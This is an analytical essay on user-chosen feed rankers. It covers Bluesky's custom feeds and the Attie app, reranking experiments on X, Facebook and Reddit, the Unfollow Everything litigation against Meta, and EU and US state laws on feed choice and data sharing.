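In March 2026 Jay Graber presented Attie, a Bluesky app for people who can't write a regular expression. A user describes a feed in ordinary words, and an AI agent writes the code for it. According to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026), Graber had stepped back as chief executive specifically to build the app, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Early users needed an invitation. According to heise's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*, they could view their feeds in Attie itself, and the company planned to bring the feeds to Bluesky later but gave no date. The company also hadn't decided whether to charge for Attie.

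The app has since expanded beyond building feeds. In July it gained Quests, a research mode for studying trends and communities on the network, according to Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026). In October Bluesky added tools for making websites, games, quizzes and polls, according to 24matins' *Attie* (2026). In September, Zhou and colleagues still described the feed builder as a beta test that people couldn't reach from the main Bluesky app.

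Attie probably affects the first premise less than one might expect. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, a blog post from the time of the launch, points out that Graze and another app, Surf, already let people build feeds without code. Language models could help operators who struggle with their tools. One operator interviewed got a pattern working without fully understanding it and now avoids touching the settings. But the operators' bigger complaints are about what happens after they build a feed: people don't find it, it attracts spammers, and running it takes constant work.

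Attie also puts Bluesky in competition with the outside developers whose tools its users depend on. In *The Marshmallow Test*, an account of the conference where Graber unveiled Attie, the developer Trezy complains that Bluesky's leaders praised community projects such as Graze and then signalled that they were willing to displace them. Bluesky has an advantage over developers who only run a feed builder, because it also runs the network and the default feed.

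### Who does the work

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who make feeds and two who develop feed-building tools, and grouped the feed makers by how they saw their role. Utility-providing creators want to deliver good posts on a subject. They tend to set up a feed and leave it alone, and they judge it by whether the right posts turn up. Community-building creators want readers to meet each other. They welcome newcomers, take part in discussions and deal with people who misbehave. One compared the job to a librarian's, making sure people aren't shouting and are putting the books back.

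Zhou and colleagues class 20 of their 24 interviewees as community builders. This can't be typical, because in two thirds of the feeds they collected, none of the latest posts (up to 500 per feed) came from the feed's creator, which fits someone who has set up a feed and left. Creators who answer a call for interviews are presumably the ones who still care about their feeds. Feeds whose creators do post in them get much more engagement, with a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies per post, against 1.6 in the others. An active creator may cause this, or people may stay where there is already a conversation.

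Nearly all of this work is unpaid. One operator had sent fans of a series thousands of messages explaining how feeds work, and said this obviously couldn't go on. Seven of the 24 wanted Bluesky to do more to help people find feeds. One of the critics said new users see the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States.

Operators also hear little from their readers. Bluesky has no way for readers to send comments to a feed, so operators look for replies under a pinned post or set up a group on another service. Their tools show figures such as how often people load a feed, but several interviewees didn't use these to make decisions. One said they were happy to share the feed and would only worry if the numbers suddenly dropped. This attitude frees operators from chasing engagement, but it also means that readers' dissatisfaction may not lead to any changes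 in the feed.

### What a feed costs and earns

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the middleware debate suggested. For You costs about $30 a month: $20 for electricity, $7 for a small rented server that relays requests to the gaming PC in the living room, and $3 for domain names. Renting a machine like that PC would cost $245 a month. Spacecowboy estimates that the same PC could serve about 2.1 million people a day with a ranker setting that needs less computation and gives slightly worse results. Willison (2026), in *Serving the For You feed*, notes that this would cover all of Bluesky's roughly one million daily active users.

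The $30 leaves out the PC and Spacecowboy's time. Paper Skygest also took Greenwood and Garg more time than money. They built a prototype in less than two days, but it was slow and could serve only a few people at once, and a public version took several more months. It runs on Amazon's cloud, with credits from an Amazon research award. MySky is far more expensive because it analyses every post on the network as it appears. Running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, so its builders advise most developers to use MySky's servers through an interface instead of running it themselves. That gives small operators access to good technology, but it would also make many feeds depend on a single supplier.

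Such dependence already exists among keyword feeds. One of the two tool developers said that about 150 sponsors used to cover most of the server bill for thousands of feeds, and that a single $1,000 grant from Bluesky paid for a couple of months. Then traffic grew around the US elections, and donations no longer covered the costs. In a public message from March 2026, quoted in Spacecowboy's post, redsolver wrote that SkyFeed was struggling. At the time, it still hosted more feeds than any other service on Bluesky. A few weeks later, Graze joined SkyFeed and a third tool, Bluesky Feed Creator, to raise money for all three. If SkyFeed closed, a large share of the network's custom feeds would have to move or stop working, however diverse they look to readers.

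Operators who want income can try selling ad space in their feeds through Graze's marketplace, at prices they set. The operator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 this way in a year and gave about half to projects that develop the AT Protocol. Ads made up about 2% of the posts. The operator approved each ad and labelled them all with a hashtag that readers could mute. A year of that income would pay For You's bills several times over, but it would cover only about a month of the full MySky system's costs.

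Others objected to making money this way at all. One said that an operator whose feed only collects a hashtag has little to sell, because somebody else will build the same feed without ads. Many also felt uneasy about profiting from other people's artwork, though they didn't mind donations or ads that only covered costs. One operator disagreed and thought that whoever builds and maintains a feed has a right to "a couple of bucks", especially when the advertisers are self-published authors paying $20 and not large companies.

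Maréchal expected that outside providers would either copy the platforms' advertising business or depend on funders with their own priorities. So far, most of Bluesky's operators have avoided both by not being businesses. The first premise holds for building rankers on a network of this size. It holds less firmly for keeping them running, because a hobbyist can lose interest, run out of money or get a new job, and nobody has to take over. X has far more posts, so a ranker for it would need a much larger machine than Spacecowboy's, even if X gave it a firehose.

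### Conflicts inside a feed

A feed operator who replaces the platform's formula faces some of the same conflicts as the platform. Keyword feeds generally show every reader the same posts, so one person's decision about what belongs in a feed applies to everyone who uses it or wants to appear in it. This is small-scale aggregation, much like that on a Mastodon server, except that a reader can keep several feeds at once and ignore any of them.

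Some of these decisions determine who may take part. One art feed in the interviews forbids AI-generated images and bans people who post them. This protects illustrators and suits readers who want human-made art, but it disadvantages people who make pictures with AI and readers who enjoy them. Another feed shows only authors below a certain number of followers, which gives newcomers an audience by excluding more popular authors. Bluesky Feed Creator lets an operator link several feeds and block a person from all of them at once.

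Operators also decide what counts as part of a feed's subject. The operator of a feed for a professional community allows posts about Israel bombing hospitals because they are medically relevant, but acknowledges that some people might take offence. Excluding the posts would also be defensible. The operator listens to the community but makes the final decision, as did everyone Zhou and colleagues asked about feedback.

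Feeds can affect people who post on Bluesky, even if they have never heard of those feeds. A keyword feed collects any post that matches. One operator considers this a great advantage, because a stranger who mentions wanting to learn a board game gets a welcome from people who play it. On a less friendly subject, the same mechanism could show a stranger's remark to a crowd they never meant to address. If the feed carries ads, their post also helps earn money for someone else. The operators who don't want to profit from other people's art are in effect weighing the interests of people who post against their own. X's multiplier for paying accounts raises the same problem, but with millions of dollars involved instead of a few.

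### To whom operators answer

A reader's main power over a feed's operator is to stop using the feed, which is easy because the reader stays on the same network. But the reader first has to notice that the feed has changed. One interviewee turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that an operator could secretly sell a popular feed to somebody with an agenda, as people already do with large Reddit accounts.

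Switching feeds does little for authors, since someone banned from an art feed loses its audience and can't get it back by reading a different one. They can start a rival feed, which takes minutes if the original is a simple hashtag search, but that doesn't bring the readers over. Regaining the audience therefore depends mainly on whether the operator is willing to reconsider. One interviewee preferred Bluesky to Twitter because an operator can remove someone from a feed's list after a bad post, talk it over with them and put them back. Paper Skygest is unusual in also having institutional oversight, since a university ethics board approved the research that Greenwood and Garg conduct with it.

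Zhou and colleagues suggest making operators more accountable by showing readers how a feed works. Readers of most feeds can see only a description and the posts the feed selects, although some tools publish the full definition of every feed they host. If a keyword feed's full definition is public, spammers can add the exact words to every post. Operators already fight people who attach the ten most popular hashtags to Amazon product links. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose publishing samples of what a feed includes and leaves out. Readers could then notice if a feed had changed its subject, and authors could see what kind of post gets in, without giving spammers the list of words.

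## Changing a feed without the platform's permission

Bluesky gives every developer a stream of almost everything people post there. The largest platforms offer outside rankers nothing comparable, so the second premise, that platforms let these rankers in or are legally required to, is much harder to defend for those platforms. But a feed has to reach the user's browser to be read, and users can install software there that rearranges it. Technologists call this adversarial interoperability, which means making a tool work with a platform without the platform's permission. Ad blockers are the most familiar example.

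### How a browser extension reranks a feed

A browser extension is an add-on that can, if the user allows it, read and alter the pages a browser displays. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how researchers can use one to change a feed:

1. The user opens the site, and the browser asks the platform for posts.
2. The extension intercepts the batch of posts that comes back, before the page displays it.
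3. It sends the posts to another server, where a program scores them. The program might look for keywords or use a language model.
4. The server returns the batch in a new order, perhaps with some posts removed and others added, and the page displays it as though it had come from the platform.

The user sees the usual site after a slightly longer wait. The delay was about three seconds in the first experiment described below.

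An extension's biggest limit is that it normally sees only the posts the platform has already picked. If the platform picked them for engagement, they may all have scored high on it. The extension can easily move a post down, but it can move a good post up only if the platform has included one. Piccardi and colleagues suggest several ways around this, such as simulating scrolling to load more posts or copying suitable posts from other people's feeds.

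These extensions also work only in a browser on a computer, while most people read social media on their phones. They depend on how a site delivers its posts, which the company can change at any time. One ranker in the larger experiment below ran for about two weeks before its developers noticed that it worked on x.com but not for people who still used twitter.com.

### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used such an extension to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party more. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, November 2025) reports their experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the details.

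A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. They made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment changed anything.

The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then reranked them for seven days for randomly chosen participants. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, and exposure rose by 23%. The researchers took the added posts from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full pool of posts.

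Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

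Participants shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The reranking did not significantly affect how often people liked or reposted posts, or how long they spent on X.

About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. This strengthens the experiment, because people who don't know what has changed can't easily give the answers they think the researchers want. But middleware users would know what they had picked and might react to it differently.

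### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for about six months instead of a week, and on Facebook, X and Reddit at once instead of one platform. It began in September 2024 and involved 9,386 people. The "prosocial" rankers were meant to improve relations between political camps, or at least inform people better. Three came from a competition judged by experts. The team added two built on software from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that detects qualities such as curiosity or insult in text.

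- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and the like.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that went against party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
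- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 news organisations with high reliability ratings and varied politics, matched to topics the person already saw. These made up at most 15% of a day's posts.

The extension sent the first few dozen posts to the team's server, which had half a second to respond. It left advertisements where they were and reordered the other posts around them. It couldn't move a post from a later batch into one already on the screen. The control group's posts were also sent to the server but came back unchanged, so that a slower site couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

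The team that built the rankers made many small judgments like those of platform employees. For example, they dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments.

Stray and colleagues had registered in advance that they would pool all five rankers and compare them with the control group. Their polarisation index combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations with the rankers. If a hundred people stood in line from least to most polarised, that would move someone in the middle by about one place.

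On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. That change isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the change in the whole index is. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. They also compare it with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, but that figure measured only feelings toward the other party, so the two results agree more clearly in direction than in size.

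The table gives each ranker's effect on the index, on a separate index of good and bad experiences on social media, and on active minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes) | X (minutes) | Reddit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
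| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

All five rankers reduced polarisation, but only two did so significantly, and the experiment was too small to show that these two were better than the rest.

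The rankers reduced time on Facebook by about 7% and increased time on X by about 11%. Across the three platforms together, people spent 0.19 minutes a day less, a drop of about 2% that isn't significant at the 5% level. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that nobody knows why X differed. The title fits the X result better than the Facebook one, since Facebook's managers would surely notice a 7% fall. The X result suggests that a platform's own ranker doesn't always keep people there as long as possible, so a platform might sometimes gain by allowing outside rankers.

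People's experiences got slightly worse. The index measured whether they had recently had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often unpleasant, that people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs, and that these rankers may have displaced political posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

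There is stronger statistical evidence for this decline than for the fall in polarisation. The decline is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), compared with a little over twice for polarisation. The study had ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The polarisation result would therefore be less convincing on its own, but Piccardi and colleagues had already found a change in the same direction.

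Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The effects could plausibly be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankers, though the experiment couldn't test this. The extension didn't change what participants saw on their phones, and nobody else's feed changed, so people posting had no reason to write differently.

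### Assigned rankers and reluctant installers

The team randomly assigned each participant a ranker, which is the right way to measure a ranker's effects but gives no evidence about which one people would choose. That could matter a lot, because Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and also worsened people's experience the most. People who didn't want more news would probably have switched it off, though those who did might have enjoyed it.

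*The Ranking Effect* (2025) briefly describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that is closer to middleware in this respect. It let users rerank their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. After the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, several members of its team began work on the system now called MySky so that people on Bluesky could choose rankers of this kind.

Recruiting participants was very hard. The team had budgeted $20 per install of the extension, but advertisements on Facebook, X and Reddit cost $50 to $90 per install, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. The team turned to about a dozen market-research firms instead, and more than 250,000 people started a screening survey. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and so entered the final sample. By the last survey, in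 January 2025, 3,739 people were still responding.

These numbers don't amount to a rejection of outside rankers. The team left everyone's feed in its normal order for at least two weeks after sign-up, so people who removed the extension in the first week had never seen a ranker at work. Stray and colleagues attribute those early removals to confusion about when participants would get paid. The researchers also needed desktop users willing to fill in long surveys, a restriction that a company selling a ranker wouldn't face.

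Still, a ranker that the platform hasn't approved has to recruit users one at a time outside the app and ask each of them for permission to read everything in the feed, whereas a Bluesky user can add a feed with a tap. The software for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost more than $400,000, while the For You feed on Bluesky costs its operator about $30 a month. Part of the difference comes from having to work around companies that don't give outside rankers access, though the more expensive system also worked on three platforms and collected data for research.

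### Unfollow Everything

A platform can also ban or sue the people who make such tools. In 2021 Louis Barclay, a programmer in Britain, released a browser extension called Unfollow Everything. Zuckerman explains on his website that it unfollowed all of a person's Facebook friends and the pages they followed. The person kept their friends and could still visit their pages, but the feed was empty or full of spammy recommendations.

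Unlike a reranker, the extension changed settings in the user's account. Prospect pointed out that the feed was therefore empty in Facebook's phone app too. Researchers in Switzerland were using the extension to study whether people are happier with less Facebook.

In July 2021, Facebook's lawyers wrote to Barclay demanding that he stop. According to Innovation Village, they accused him of enabling "unauthorized functionality", including mass unfollowing, and cited terms of use that forbid automated access to users' content and interference with Facebook's intended operation. The company also banned him for life. Barclay took the tool down, Ortutay (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

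Facebook had done something similar before to Power.com, which offered a single login for several social networks. Facebook won a case against the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Techdirt's *Facebook Banning & Threatening People For Making Facebook Better* blames that case for the end of the company.

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version, Unfollow Everything 2.0, and let users volunteer data for a study of how it affected them. He didn't want a letter like the one Barclay got, so on 1 May 2024 lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute sued Meta, Facebook's owner, on his behalf. They asked a federal court in California to declare the tool legal before he released it.

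### The argument from Section 230

The suit relied mainly on Section 230(c)(2)(B) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 is best known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but this provision protects those who give other people the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to the antivirus company Kaspersky, whose software had blocked another company's programs.

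The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and two other civil-liberties organisations supported Zuckerman. Their *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024) argues partly from history. In 1995 the Senate wanted to punish people who sent indecent material to children, while the House of Representatives preferred to help parents filter what reached their homes. The final law declares a policy of encouraging technologies that "maximize user control" over the information people receive. Parents who buy a filter leave the choosing to its maker, and people who install Unfollow Everything 2.0 would do the same.

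They then argue from the text that Zuckerman would count as a provider of an online service and that unfollowing restricts access to posts. Whether a post is objectionable, they say, depends on the person reading it, and Facebook can make only general judgments about that. They add that Congress can't have meant to let a platform escape the provision by forbidding such tools in its terms of service, since the immunity would then be worth very little.

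This reading seems reasonable for a tool that empties a feed, but it works less well for middleware in general. A ranker that pushes hostile posts down might count as restricting access to them, but Add News only adds posts, which is hard to call a restriction. A win for Zuckerman would probably have protected filters but left it uncertain whether many rankers were protected. Immunity from lawsuits also does not oblige a platform to cooperate. Meta could still have changed its site to break the extension, or closed the accounts of people who used it.

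### A dismissal without an answer

The court never ruled on any of this. Meta asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss the case because the tool didn't exist yet. Meta said in its motion, as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To Zuckerman*, that it first needed a chance to evaluate how the tool worked.

Corley agreed that the case had come too soon. US federal courts may decide only real disputes, and she found that this one was still hypothetical in her written order of 22 November 2024 in *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Zuckerman had outlined the program but had no working code. He expected to finish it within six weeks of a favourable ruling. Corley wrote that the dispute had to be about his specific tool, and she thought too much could change before it was finished, including how it would interact with Facebook.

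Zuckerman and Meta also had no contact about the tool before the lawsuit. In Corley's view, Meta's threats against Barclay and its suits against other developers didn't show that it would sue Zuckerman, because he had no connection with those developers. She said she would have declined the case even if she'd had the power to hear it, because a ruling based on guesses about the finished program might not settle anything.

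Under this ruling, developers have to spend money on a tool before they can learn whether it is legal, but they may not have to release it first. Corley noted that Zuckerman had given no reason why writing the code would itself get him into trouble. He could apparently have built a working version, asked Meta about it and returned to court before releasing it to the public.

She dismissed the case without prejudice, so Zuckerman may file it again, but there is no sign that he has. The Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page lists the case as concluded and records nothing after the dismissal.

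### Privacy and security

The companies have a better case against these tools than their critics sometimes admit, because an extension can't rerank a feed without reading it, and a feed is mostly other people's posts. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants agreed to let the team record what they saw, and the team collected 196 million items. The people who wrote those items had not agreed, and on Facebook some of them had presumably been writing for their friends. Keller raised this problem about middleware, and a browser extension doesn't avoid it. A university ethics board approved the experiment, and the team plans to anonymise the data carefully before releasing it, but a platform can't count on every developer to take such precautions.

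Piccardi and colleagues warn of a related danger, that an extension could expose something private by copying posts from one person's feed into another's.

Facebook has particular reason to worry because the public has blamed it before for an outside app's misuse of data. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never installed the quiz app that collected it, and the public blamed Facebook at least as much as the app's maker. A platform also can't easily distinguish a careful university extension from a malicious one, because both read and alter the same pages. Even a safe tool can become dangerous if its owner sells it. These risks suggest that Meta had reasons besides delay for wanting to examine Zuckerman's program before a court approved it.

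These worries don't apply equally to every tool. Unfollow Everything needed a list of the friends and pages a person followed, but it didn't have to send their posts anywhere. Zuckerman promised stronger privacy protection in his version, and people could use it without joining his study. Facebook's complaints to Barclay about mass unfollowing and its site's "intended operation" had little to do with privacy. A ranker that ran entirely on the user's computer would also avoid many of these problems, and language models now need little enough computing power to make that realistic for at least some kinds of ranking.

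Letting readers choose their rankers doesn't remove the conflict between a reader's wish to rearrange a feed and a friend's wish to keep a post among friends. Where no statute gives outsiders a right of access, the platform decides which wish prevails through its terms of service, even though it earns more when people keep scrolling through the feed it designed.

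## What the law requires of platforms

Lawmakers in Europe, China and several American states have tried to give users more control over their feeds, but they impose very different duties on platforms. A law can require a platform to offer a non-profiled feed, which is ordered without using a profile of the user (by time, for instance), or to make a particular feed the default. It can also require the platform to share a user's data with other services, or to admit third-party rankers, so that someone could open Instagram and read a feed ordered by a company other than Meta. Only a duty to admit third-party rankers would give the second premise the legal backing it needs.

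### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, deals with feeds in three articles. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Instagram, for example, needs one for its main feed and another for Reels, its short-video section. Article 27 covers these platforms and many smaller ones, and requires them to explain in their terms what matters most in their rankings. If a platform has several ranking options, Article 27(3) requires it to let users pick one and change it at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Article 25 forbids "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate people or make it hard for them to choose freely.

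A platform can satisfy all three articles with one chronological feed that it built itself. It may keep the profiled feed as the default, and it doesn't have to let anyone else supply another option. China has had a similar rule since March 2022. Article 17 of its regulations on algorithmic recommendation requires services to offer either an option that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off.

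### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had non-profiled feeds in 2025, but they soon switched users who chose one back to a profiled feed. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to Ireland's regulator in April that Meta was preventing users from making a non-profiled feed their default. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked an Amsterdam court for an urgent order before the Dutch elections of 29 October.

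According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the group complained that the non-profiled option was hard to find. It also complained that the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone started a new session or moved between sections, and that people who chose the non-profiled feed got a different interface that lacked important functions.

The court largely agreed on 2 October 2025. It gave Meta two weeks to start keeping a Dutch user's choice of feed even after the user visited another section or closed the app. By the same deadline, Meta had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible where it wasn't, such as in Reels and on Facebook's home page. The judge reasoned that users choose the non-profiled feed deliberately, and that moving to another part of the app doesn't deliberately undo that choice. The court also found that making people choose again each time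 would wear them out, which it called choice fatigue, and that this too was contrary to Article 25.

Meta argued that any order should expire after the elections, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that the company didn't intend to comply. That goes a little far, since lawyers often ask for a short order and, failing that, a later deadline. But the changes did come too late for the elections that had made the case most pressing, because on 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year.

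Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March while the company dealt with bugs. By then it had also withdrawn its more fundamental objections from the appeal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd. versus Stichting Bits of Freedom* (2026) therefore deals mostly with urgency and money. Meta still denies that it broke the Digital Services Act and plans to argue this in full proceedings, so the Dutch courts have not yet finally decided what Articles 27 and 38 require.

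On 10 March the appeal judges kept the penalty of €100,000 for each day of incomplete compliance but raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

The judges also rejected the group's complaint about the small "v" beside "For You", because they thought users would understand that it opens a menu. They didn't consider the functions missing from the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had made no formal demand about them. The missing functions may matter more in the long run. A company that has to offer an alternative to its best-earning feed has little reason to make the alternative good, and an order about buttons doesn't change that incentive.

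Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reconsider the facts. The case was still pending when Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) appeared in August. After months of testing the apps, the group concluded that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders, but still questioned whether it had done so on time. Checking was difficult because Meta often shows different groups of users different versions of an interface, so testers couldn't easily tell whether a missing button was a violation, a bug or an experiment.

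These orders protect only users in the Netherlands. A decision by the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, could apply throughout the EU, but Fabbri notes that the Commission hasn't issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3). In July 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations. Those findings cover the harm a feed may do and how well Meta assessed that harm, but not who may write the ranker.

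### Default feeds for minors

Some American states regulate default feeds, but only for minors. In 2024, California's governor signed a law against social media addiction among minors, as PYMNTS reported in *Newsom Vetoes California Privacy Bill That Upped Consumer Data Control*. The law, SB 976, bars platforms from showing minors a feed ranked with data about them unless a parent consents. Platforms can still show them posts from accounts they follow, newest first. New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, the same year and left its attorney general to write the detailed rules.

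Other states regulate the features around the feed. A 2024 Utah law targeted autoplaying videos, endless feeds and frequent notifications for minors, according to the privacy group EPIC. In February 2026, South Carolina imposed new duties toward users under 18 and gave platforms no time to prepare, according to the law firm Parker Poe's client alert *South Carolina Enacts Social Media Regulation Act and Raises Age for 'Minors'* (2026).

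In California, the legislature rather than the reader chooses the default feed for a fifteen-year-old, and a parent decides whether it can be changed. There may be good reasons for this, but it is a clear case of aggregation, because one rule covers all teenagers even though some would do better with a personalised feed and others would do worse.

### Utah's duty to share data

Utah was the first state to require platforms to share users' data with other services. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2026, and an amended text replaces it on 1 July 2027. (An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2169* (2026), describes the amendment as postponing the law until 2027, but Utah's code lists the original text as effective in the meantime.)

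The act requires social media companies to build an interface through which users can share personal data with other services and let third parties see what they post. The interface must use an open protocol with no licence fees, and the company's terms can't favour one service over another. The data include the user's "social graph", which covers their connections, posts, comments and reactions. The Harvard Ash Center points out in its explanation of the act that existing tools such as Google Takeout omit the social graph.

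Suppose Dana lives in Salt Lake City and wants an outside company to rank her Facebook feed. She can use the act to send that company her own posts, comments and list of friends, from which it could learn a good deal about her tastes. But the company wouldn't receive the posts she might read today, because other people wrote them, and Facebook wouldn't have to display posts in the order the company recommended. The act would help Dana move to a rival network, which is closer to what the legislature had in mind, but it wouldn't help her stay on Facebook with a different ranker.

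A ranking company could try to get around this by asking each of Dana's friends to share their posts with it, then showing her the results in its own app. The act even requires platforms to notify authorised third parties when a user posts something new. But it gives these rights only to people in Utah, so a cousin in Nevada couldn't use them. Every friend would also have to sign up.

The act also expressly exempts companies from giving access to "proprietary algorithms, ranking systems, or other internal operating mechanisms", or to anything they have inferred about a user. Facebook doesn't have to share its predictions of what Dana will like, so an outside ranker has to start from her raw data. A clause in the original text might have helped by requiring companies to offer other social media companies an equivalent of the internal interfaces they build for their own services. The Utah Legislature's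 *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) delete that clause and add that no company has to receive data through the interface.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the act from its existing budget and can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. One fine would be trivial for a large platform, but the total could grow quickly if the state counted each affected user as a separate violation. Neither the division nor any platform appears to have gone to court over the act so far.

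The South Dakota Legislature followed in March 2026 with *Senate Bill 111*, which applies from July 2027 to services with more than 100 million monthly users. People will be able to export their data once or continuously, with updates at least every 24 hours, but again no service has to import data.

Similar bills have had mixed results in other states. Virginia's passed the state senate 40–0 (Stout, *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending*, 2026) but failed on 9 March (LegiList, *SB 85*, 2026). A New Hampshire committee rejected another 16–0. California's AB 2169 would extend data sharing to people's conversations with AI models, and copies Utah's exemption for ranking systems. A committee passed it in April 2026 (LegiPlex, *California Assembly Bill AB2169*, 2026), although the committee's analysis suggested that the bill might be premature and that a group of experts should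 study the subject first.

Supporters of these bills hope that platforms will treat people better once leaving is easy. Stout, a critic, doubts that many people want to move their data, and cites research finding that compulsory interoperability in China mostly helped other large platforms and did little for small ones. If Stout is right, a law like Utah's may not do much even for competition between networks. It could still help a ranking company that needs to know a new customer's tastes on the first day.

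### Whether a friend's posts may go to a stranger's ranker

A ranker for Dana's feed would have to read her friends' posts, so it would raise the same privacy problem as a browser extension. Utah's legislature faced a version of this problem within a year, because a person's social graph inevitably contains information about others. The legislature's two texts treat consent differently.

| | Original text, from July 2026 | Amended text, from July 2027 |
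|---|---|---|
| Friends' public replies to the user's posts | Part of the user's social graph | No longer part of it |
| Messages and posts that friends marked private | Excluded | Excluded |
| Consent | "The user's", with no separate rule for friends | Also the friend's, before the friend's data leaves in someone else's graph |
| Time to carry out a consent decision | Not specified | Five business days |

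Suppose Eli leaves a public comment under Dana's photograph. Under the original text, the comment is part of Dana's social graph and can go with it to another service. It is unclear whether Eli has to agree, because the act requires "the user's consent" without saying what happens when the data concern two users. The amended text takes Eli's comment out of Dana's graph and requires his consent before any other personal data about him leaves with the graph. If "user" has its defined meaning in the amended text, this protects Eli only while he is in Utah.

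Stout argues that requiring consent from everyone affected would make interoperability practically impossible. This seems too strong for the Utah amendment, under which only the data of friends who don't respond is left out of the transfer. But Stout is right that little data might be transferred as a result. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of technology companies, raised the opposite worry about South Dakota's law, which doesn't require friends' consent. It wrote that if one person in a network moves to a careless service, other people's data could end up under security standards they never accepted.

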